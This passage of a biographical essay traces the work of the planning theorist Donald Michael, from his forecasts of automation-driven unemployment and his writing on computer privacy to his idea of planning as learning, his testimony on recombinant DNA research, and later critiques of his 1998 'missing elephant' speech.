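Unemployment rose from 5.5% to 9.7% over the period, but the final year, 1982, was one of deep recession after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation. The rate had been 5.8% in 1979, and it fell close to 5% by 1989, when computers were far more common. Teenage unemployment rose from about 15% to 23%, which fits Michael's concern for the young, but the recession affects this comparison too. There was no vast programme of public tasks and no general move to very short hours.

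Some evidence of the pattern he described has appeared in 2026, long after his deadline. Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reported a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". They named AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13%, among the new graduates most exposed to AI. These findings make Michael's point about hiring look stronger than it did in 1982, but the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment was falling.

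### Computers and privacy

In October 1964 Michael published a speculative essay in the *George Washington Law Review* on what computers might do to the freedom and privacy of the people in their files. In the pamphlet he had already imagined a central computer that could check anyone's fingerprints against a nationwide credit rating, but there he was interested in how it would affect bank tellers.

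The essay became topical two years later, when Congress considered a proposal for a national data center to bring together federal records. A House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, held hearings on the computer and invasion of privacy on 26–28 July 1966 and reprinted the essay in the record. According to *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022), these were among four congressional hearings on the subject in 1966 and 1967, and speakers mostly saw the state as the main threat to privacy.

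Michael had expressed a similar view in 1962, when he warned about the power of a government that alone could collect and process so much information. Congress never approved the data center. The reprint put his essay in front of the people debating the proposal, but that is not evidence that he changed their minds.

### *The Next Generation*

Michael's 1965 book *The Next Generation* applied the same kind of forecasting to young people. He surveyed likely developments in technology and society over about the next twenty years, and the French edition was titled *USA 1985*. Bell complained that the book was of little use to a serious student because it covered twelve important areas of technology in twenty pages.

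Young people had been one of Michael's main concerns in the pamphlet. The Labor Department expected 26 million adolescents to look for work in the 1960s, and about 30% were dropping out of high school. He wanted young people trained for work that machines would not soon take over, but doubted that schools and employers knew what that work would be.

In the book, Michael predicted that within ten to twenty years cybernation would "disrupt the whole labor market, from executives to menials". He later explained that he chose "disrupt" rather than "unemploy" to include people who kept their jobs but found the work or its status radically different. As an illustration, he quoted Harold Seidman, a federal budget official, who expected many government employees either to compete for fewer jobs or to change occupation several times.

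This was more useful advice for a young person than a warning of mass unemployment, because it suggested preparing for several careers. It also fits the following decades better, but it is a much safer prediction, since almost any large change in how people work could count as disruption.

He also took his forecasts to parents and teachers. Selin and Collyns list an article called "Your Kids When They Grow Up" in *Changing Times*, a personal finance magazine, and another in the National Education Association's journal in January 1966, which the association also made into a 17-minute filmstrip. That June he testified to a congressional subcommittee about what cybernation meant for the goals of education.

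## Planning as a way of learning, 1968–2000

Michael concluded in 1962 that controlling cybernation would take more national planning than Americans would accept. After moving to the University of Michigan in 1967, he spent most of his remaining career studying the underlying problem of why governments and other organisations are so bad at preparing for the distant future, and what their leaders and staff would have to do differently.

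### *The Unprepared Society*

In *The Unprepared Society* (1968), Michael made the case for long-range social planning, in which governments and other organisations deliberately prepare for social conditions many years ahead. He argued that society needed institutions for forecasting, and he put some of his hopes in education, which he thought could teach future policymakers the right values. Selin and Collyns list Swedish, Japanese and Korean editions of the book published by 1973.

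In *Review of The Unprepared Society*, the Israeli policy scholar Yehezkel Dror (1969) complained that Michael had ignored existing methods for making decisions about an uncertain future. One was sequential decision-making, in which people decide in stages and use what they learn at each stage. For example, a town that is unsure whether its population will grow can buy land for a school now and decide in five years whether to build. Another was contingency planning, in which people prepare a response to each of several possible events.

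This was a fair criticism of a book about planning for a precarious future, because neither method depends on correct predictions. To use either one, though, an organisation has to admit that it doesn't know what will happen, watch for signs that it should change course and then act on them. Michael's next book was about why organisations find this hard.

Dror also doubted that schools could teach social values, that such values would prepare people for later decisions, and that the people who held them would become leaders. Michael's argument depended on all three being true. Dror still recommended the book, partly because its debatable claims would prompt discussion.

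### Why prediction is not enough

In August 1970 Michael gave a lecture in Honolulu on why societies find change hard to manage. He published it as *Technology and the Management of Change* (1973). By then he was professor of psychology and of planning and public policy at Michigan.

Michael argued that the first effects of a new technology are the easiest to manage. The later effects matter at least as much, and they depend on how people and institutions respond to the first ones and to each other. Society also produces large changes unrelated to the plan. He thought chance events and individual personalities would matter more as societies modernised, because closer connections would spread their effects further.

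Planners also lacked the facts. Researchers had few records that followed people and institutions over time, so they could not tell which theory of social change was right. "We literally do not know what we are talking about much of the time," Michael told his audience. He was not reassured by agreement among experts either, since it might only show that they had been trained to notice the same things.

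He rejected the popular argument that the Moon landing proved Americans could do anything if they had the will, because he did not see society as just another engineering problem. The goal of reaching the Moon stayed fixed, but a social programme may take twenty years, and by the end people may no longer want what it was meant to achieve.

Michael believed American habits made planning even harder. People credited progress to private firms that took opportunities as they came, and so saw little need for government planning. Managers were expected to be rational and hide their feelings, which made it harder for them to work together. He thought guiding social change would require much better theories and methods than anyone had, and that the chances of success were slim.

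### *On Learning to Plan*

Michael's main book, *On Learning to Plan—And Planning to Learn* (1973), was about how to plan despite these problems. According to Millett, Michael thought trial and error was wasteful and societies needed long-term purposes, but he also thought most plans were misleading and perhaps dishonest, because nobody can know the future.

Michael's solution was to treat planning as a way of learning. An organisation states what it expects to happen and what it wants to achieve, acts, compares the results with its expectations, and then changes its methods and, if necessary, its goals. It should also learn from each round how to plan better. Millett quotes Michael's remark that planning "becomes the pedagogy for social learning". Without a reliable theory of social change, organisations would have to learn from planning as scientists learn from laboratory experiments.

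Most of the book is about why people resist working this way. In the reissue, *Learning to plan--and planning to learn* (Michael, 1997), two of the three parts are about the "burdens" of change, one on people and the other on organisations.

The first personal burden is uncertainty. Leaders get much of their authority from seeming to know what to do, so a leader who admits doubt gives rivals an opening. Error is just as threatening. If a plan is a kind of experiment, its failures are useful information, but staff who expect to be blamed will hide them. Michael wanted organisations to "embrace" error, which would mean rewarding people who reported it early.

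Planning also makes jobs more stressful. A manager may have to meet this year's targets while asking whether they are worth meeting, and may be unsure what the job will be next year. Michael called for greater "interpersonal competence", which colleagues need to discuss a failed programme without humiliating the people who ran it.

Having to reorganise often burdens organisations because each reorganisation breaks up what Michael called sentient groups, the groups to which people feel loyal. He also wanted more "boundary spanning", in which staff carry information between their organisation and people outside it. This is awkward where departments guard information because it gives them power. Feedback is unwelcome too, since it may show that a department's programme isn't working.

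The National Institute of Mental Health had funded research by Michael on these subjects, and the book has 20 pages of references. He seems to have based it mainly on other people's research and his own experience, which Millett says was largely in the public sector. These sources are reasonable support for a list of obstacles, but weaker support for the claim that organisations would cope better with the future if they overcame those obstacles.

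Researchers can test parts of the theory, such as whether staff report fewer mistakes when managers punish people for making them. Testing the whole theory is much harder, because it would mean following similar organisations for decades, some that planned in Michael's way and some that did not. No such study is known. Measurement would also be difficult, because an organisation that welcomed reports of error would record more errors than one that hid them, and so might look worse.

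### An example: who should decide about recombinant DNA?

In the mid-1970s biologists were learning to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a dangerous new organism might escape from a laboratory, and scientists paused some of the work while they examined the risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then issued safety guidelines. In May 1977 Michael testified about the research to a House subcommittee. His biography in the hearing record resolves some doubts about his earlier career. He was on the staff of Dunlap and Associates from 1956 to 1959 and of Brookings from 1959 to 1961, and then directed the Peace Research Institute in Washington.

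The subcommittee wanted to know whether risk-benefit analysis could settle the matter. This method estimates the probability and size of each good and bad outcome and compares the totals. Michael objected that an analyst can include only outcomes somebody has thought of, and that precise numbers hide the judgements behind them. Nobody understood natural environments well enough to predict what a new organism would do in one, and nobody could calculate the chance of human error. He cited the collision of two airliners at Tenerife that March, which happened despite qualified crews and rules developed over many years.

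He still thought the method was useful because it made people reason carefully and notice how the parts of a problem affected each other. He recommended several competing analyses, with many kinds of people judging them, and told the subcommittee that the country had to become "a learning society that knows it doesn't know".

In a book chapter that he also gave to the subcommittee, Michael considered who should do the judging. In an excerpt, *Who Decides Who Decides?*, Michael (1977) reasoned that since a new organism might spread anywhere, the decision belonged to the whole world and to future generations. But no world body could make it, which left national governments. He thought the NIH deliberations were admirable on the whole, but basically flawed because they left universities competing for money and prestige. Scientists were rushing to beat their rivals, while each town was left to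 worry about a risk that might spread beyond it.

He also acknowledged the risk of involving citizens in decisions about research. If a town could stop one kind of research, people could demand the same power over any research they thought might harm them, and the damage to science could be as serious as the feared damage from DNA research. He still cautiously favoured involving citizens, because challenges to scientists' authority were growing and it would take time to learn how to handle them.

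His proposals apply the 1973 theory. He wants scientists and residents to approach the problem as people learning together, not as opponents in a lawsuit. They should keep asking where they want to go, whether they are getting there and whether they still want to. He also wants people with minority views to get money and help to develop and publicise their case, because in a new field the minority may be the first to see a danger.

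In November 1975 Susan Wright, a Michigan professor, wrote to a university committee asking it to pay more attention to the risks. Michael joined the group that formed around her and helped plan public forums. Some of those involved saw the forums as mere ritual, while others hoped they would lead to new ways of making decisions. The city of Ann Arbor never insisted on a part in the initial decision, and Michael suspected that this had made the university more willing to experiment. The forums therefore tested consultation but showed little about what would happen if residents had real power.

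He also told the subcommittee that university review committees were under pressure to let colleagues do as they liked, and that researchers without tenure felt unable to voice their doubts. He had described this resistance to feedback in 1973.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who testified alongside him, agreed that risk-benefit analysis was useless for such a long-range question but denied that the risks were unprecedented. He compared them to the dangers of printing in 1644, when religious wars had shown the harm books could do. The poet John Milton had argued that the authorities should punish a book only after it did harm rather than censor it beforehand, and Dyson thought those who wanted to regulate experiments faced the same choice. The comparison is weak on the point that worried Michael most, because punishment after the harm would not recall an organism that had spread.

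Dyson did offer some support for Michael's hopes. He sat on a committee of 11 citizens in Princeton that had spent three months on the issue. The members still disagreed, some of them fundamentally, but had come to understand and respect one another. They proposed adding two residents to the university's biohazards committee.

### Competence, denial and learning

In *The New Competence: The Organization as a Learning System*, a 1980 report for SRI International, Michael was now addressing organisations in general, including businesses. He returned to the theme in a 1985 chapter on management skills. If planning is learning, having the answers is no longer enough to make a manager competent.

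In the 1980s he also became more interested in what people refuse to see. He borrowed the word "shadow" from the psychologist Carl Jung, who used it for the parts of a personality that a person does not acknowledge. His essay "Leadership's Shadow: The Dilemma of Denial" appeared in *Futures* in 1991, and the journal published a long colloquium on it in 1994. Leaders have an extra reason for denial, since others expect them to be in control. He had already written in 1955 about how people avoided thinking about the atomic bomb, and in 1998 he wrote about denial again in a book on the millennium bug, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail in 2000.

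His 1995 essay on barriers to learning reached a different audience through *Barriers and Bridges to the Renewal of Ecosystems and Institutions*, a book co-edited by the ecologist C. S. Holling. Holling was known for adaptive management, in which managers of a forest or fishery treat each policy as an experiment and adjust it as they see the results. Ecologists had arrived at this approach, which is very close to Michael's idea of planning, by studying nature.

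The second edition of *On Learning to Plan* came out in 1997 with a new foreword on the conditions for learning as Michael saw them in 1996. The same year he wrote "Is Your Company Mistake Friendly?" for the business magazine *Fast Company*.

### The missing elephant

In his 1998 speech at Saybrook, Michael retold the story of the blind people who each touch one part of an elephant and disagree about what it is. The story needs a narrator who can see the whole animal, but Michael argued that the narrator is blind too. He said that nobody, including himself, understands what is happening to humanity "in the large".

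His example was poverty. To understand it, one would need to understand technology, education, crime, family life, the economy, government and much else, and each of these is as complicated as poverty. He gave six reasons why people could not manage this:

1. They have both too much and too little information. Interpreting it takes time, and more arrives while they are doing so.
2. They do not share an order of priorities among values such as freedom and equality.
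3. They have no agreed way to decide how much background they need before acting.
4. Language puts one thought after another, while causes and effects run in circles.
5. Boundaries, such as the one between public and private, are becoming blurred. Michael thought that people need boundaries to make sense of anything.
6. People act on irrational impulses that ritual and repression used to restrain.

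Michael had said some of this in the Honolulu lecture, but he had since become more pessimistic. In 1970 he had blamed ignorance on missing data and weak theory, which research might fix. By 1998 he thought more information about society usually produced more uncertainty.

The sharpest reply came after Michael's death, in Paul Ray's *The Elephant is in the Living Room, Not Under the Street Light* (2003). Ray wrote that Michael was "wrong on every count" because he had mistaken the failures of modern institutions for limits on knowledge. On global warming, for example, Ray argued that experts had largely settled the question and that energy companies were hiding the answer. He added that engineers and planners already used diagrams and computer simulations to get around the limits of language, and that surveys show values form clusters that groups can negotiate over, rather than a hopeless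 jumble.

Ray was right about language, and his example of global warming shows that people can know important things about a very large system. But people can know that the climate is warming without knowing how societies will respond to a carbon tax, the kind of question Michael had in mind. Ray also expected a "planetary Wisdom Civilization" to solve many of these problems, a far bolder claim about the future than any of Michael's.

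Tom Atlee (2003) was more sympathetic in *Waking Up into Wholeness, Dialogue and Mystery*. He accepted Michael's case for humility but thought that the blind people could learn a good deal by comparing what they had felt. He was especially interested in Michael's admission that anyone who studies issues carefully can keep up with only a few of them, which is a serious problem for democracy. Atlee proposed choosing ordinary citizens at random, giving them time to study one issue and publishing their conclusions. Michael had been looking for something like this in the DNA debate.

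#### Does he undercut his own advice?

Michael applied his claim that nobody knows what they are talking about only to the largest questions, so it does not quite refute itself. A doctor can know how to set a broken leg without understanding the health system. But his six reasons for the claim are also about society as a whole, so the claim casts doubt on them too, and he could be surprisingly sure of them. He said, for instance, that governance "can only become less and less effective", a kind of prediction he thought nobody could make.

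Michael now said that feedback seldom arrives when people can use it. This is a more serious problem for his theory of planning, because an organisation can learn from its mistakes only if it finds out about them in time. If he was right, planning as learning works much less well than he had hoped in 1973.

Michael's answer was "tentative commitment". He thought people should study a situation carefully, then put real effort and hope into a project while accepting that they may be wrong. If they turn out to be wrong, they should change their approach or stop. He argued that doing nothing has consequences too.

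This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on understanding the whole of society. But Michael did not say how much bad news should make people stop, and without a rule agreed in advance, a leader in denial can always carry on a little longer. A tentative attitude also does not help much when a mistake might be permanent, which was his main worry about recombinant DNA in 1977.

### Influence

Millett claims that Michael used the term "the learning organization" before Peter Senge, whose best-selling book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) made it popular. Millett does not say where or when. The idea was in Michael's work by 1980, when he used nearly the same phrase in the subtitle of a report. But several people were working on it, including Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who published *Organizational Learning* in 1978. Michael deserves credit as an early contributor, but there is no sign that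 Senge took the idea from him.

Selin and Collyns list a 1972 textbook, *Contemporary Readings in Organizational Behavior*, that reprinted one of Michael's essays a year before *On Learning to Plan* came out. An admiring introductory note to an online copy of the elephant speech therefore goes too far in describing the book as written before there was a field of organisational behaviour.

Michael had a good reputation among planners for a time. *A contingent planning model for programs and projects*, an article on how to plan across several organisations, cited his 1973 book first in a list of work by "leading planning theorists". It also criticised writing on planning for generally lacking specific, workable steps. That is a fair criticism of Michael, who was much better at explaining why people resist learning than at telling managers what to do in practice.

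His reputation lasted longer in futures studies. *Futures* still called *On Learning to Plan* a pioneering work in 2001, but by 2010 Millett described it as an obscure book, long out of print. That year Triarchy Press tried to revive interest in Michael with *In Search of the Missing Elephant* (2010), a collection of five essays with an introduction by Graham Leicester of the International Futures Forum in Scotland. Millett recommended it to business managers, who were dealing with a deep recession, and advised them to treat their plans as guidelines rather than contracts.
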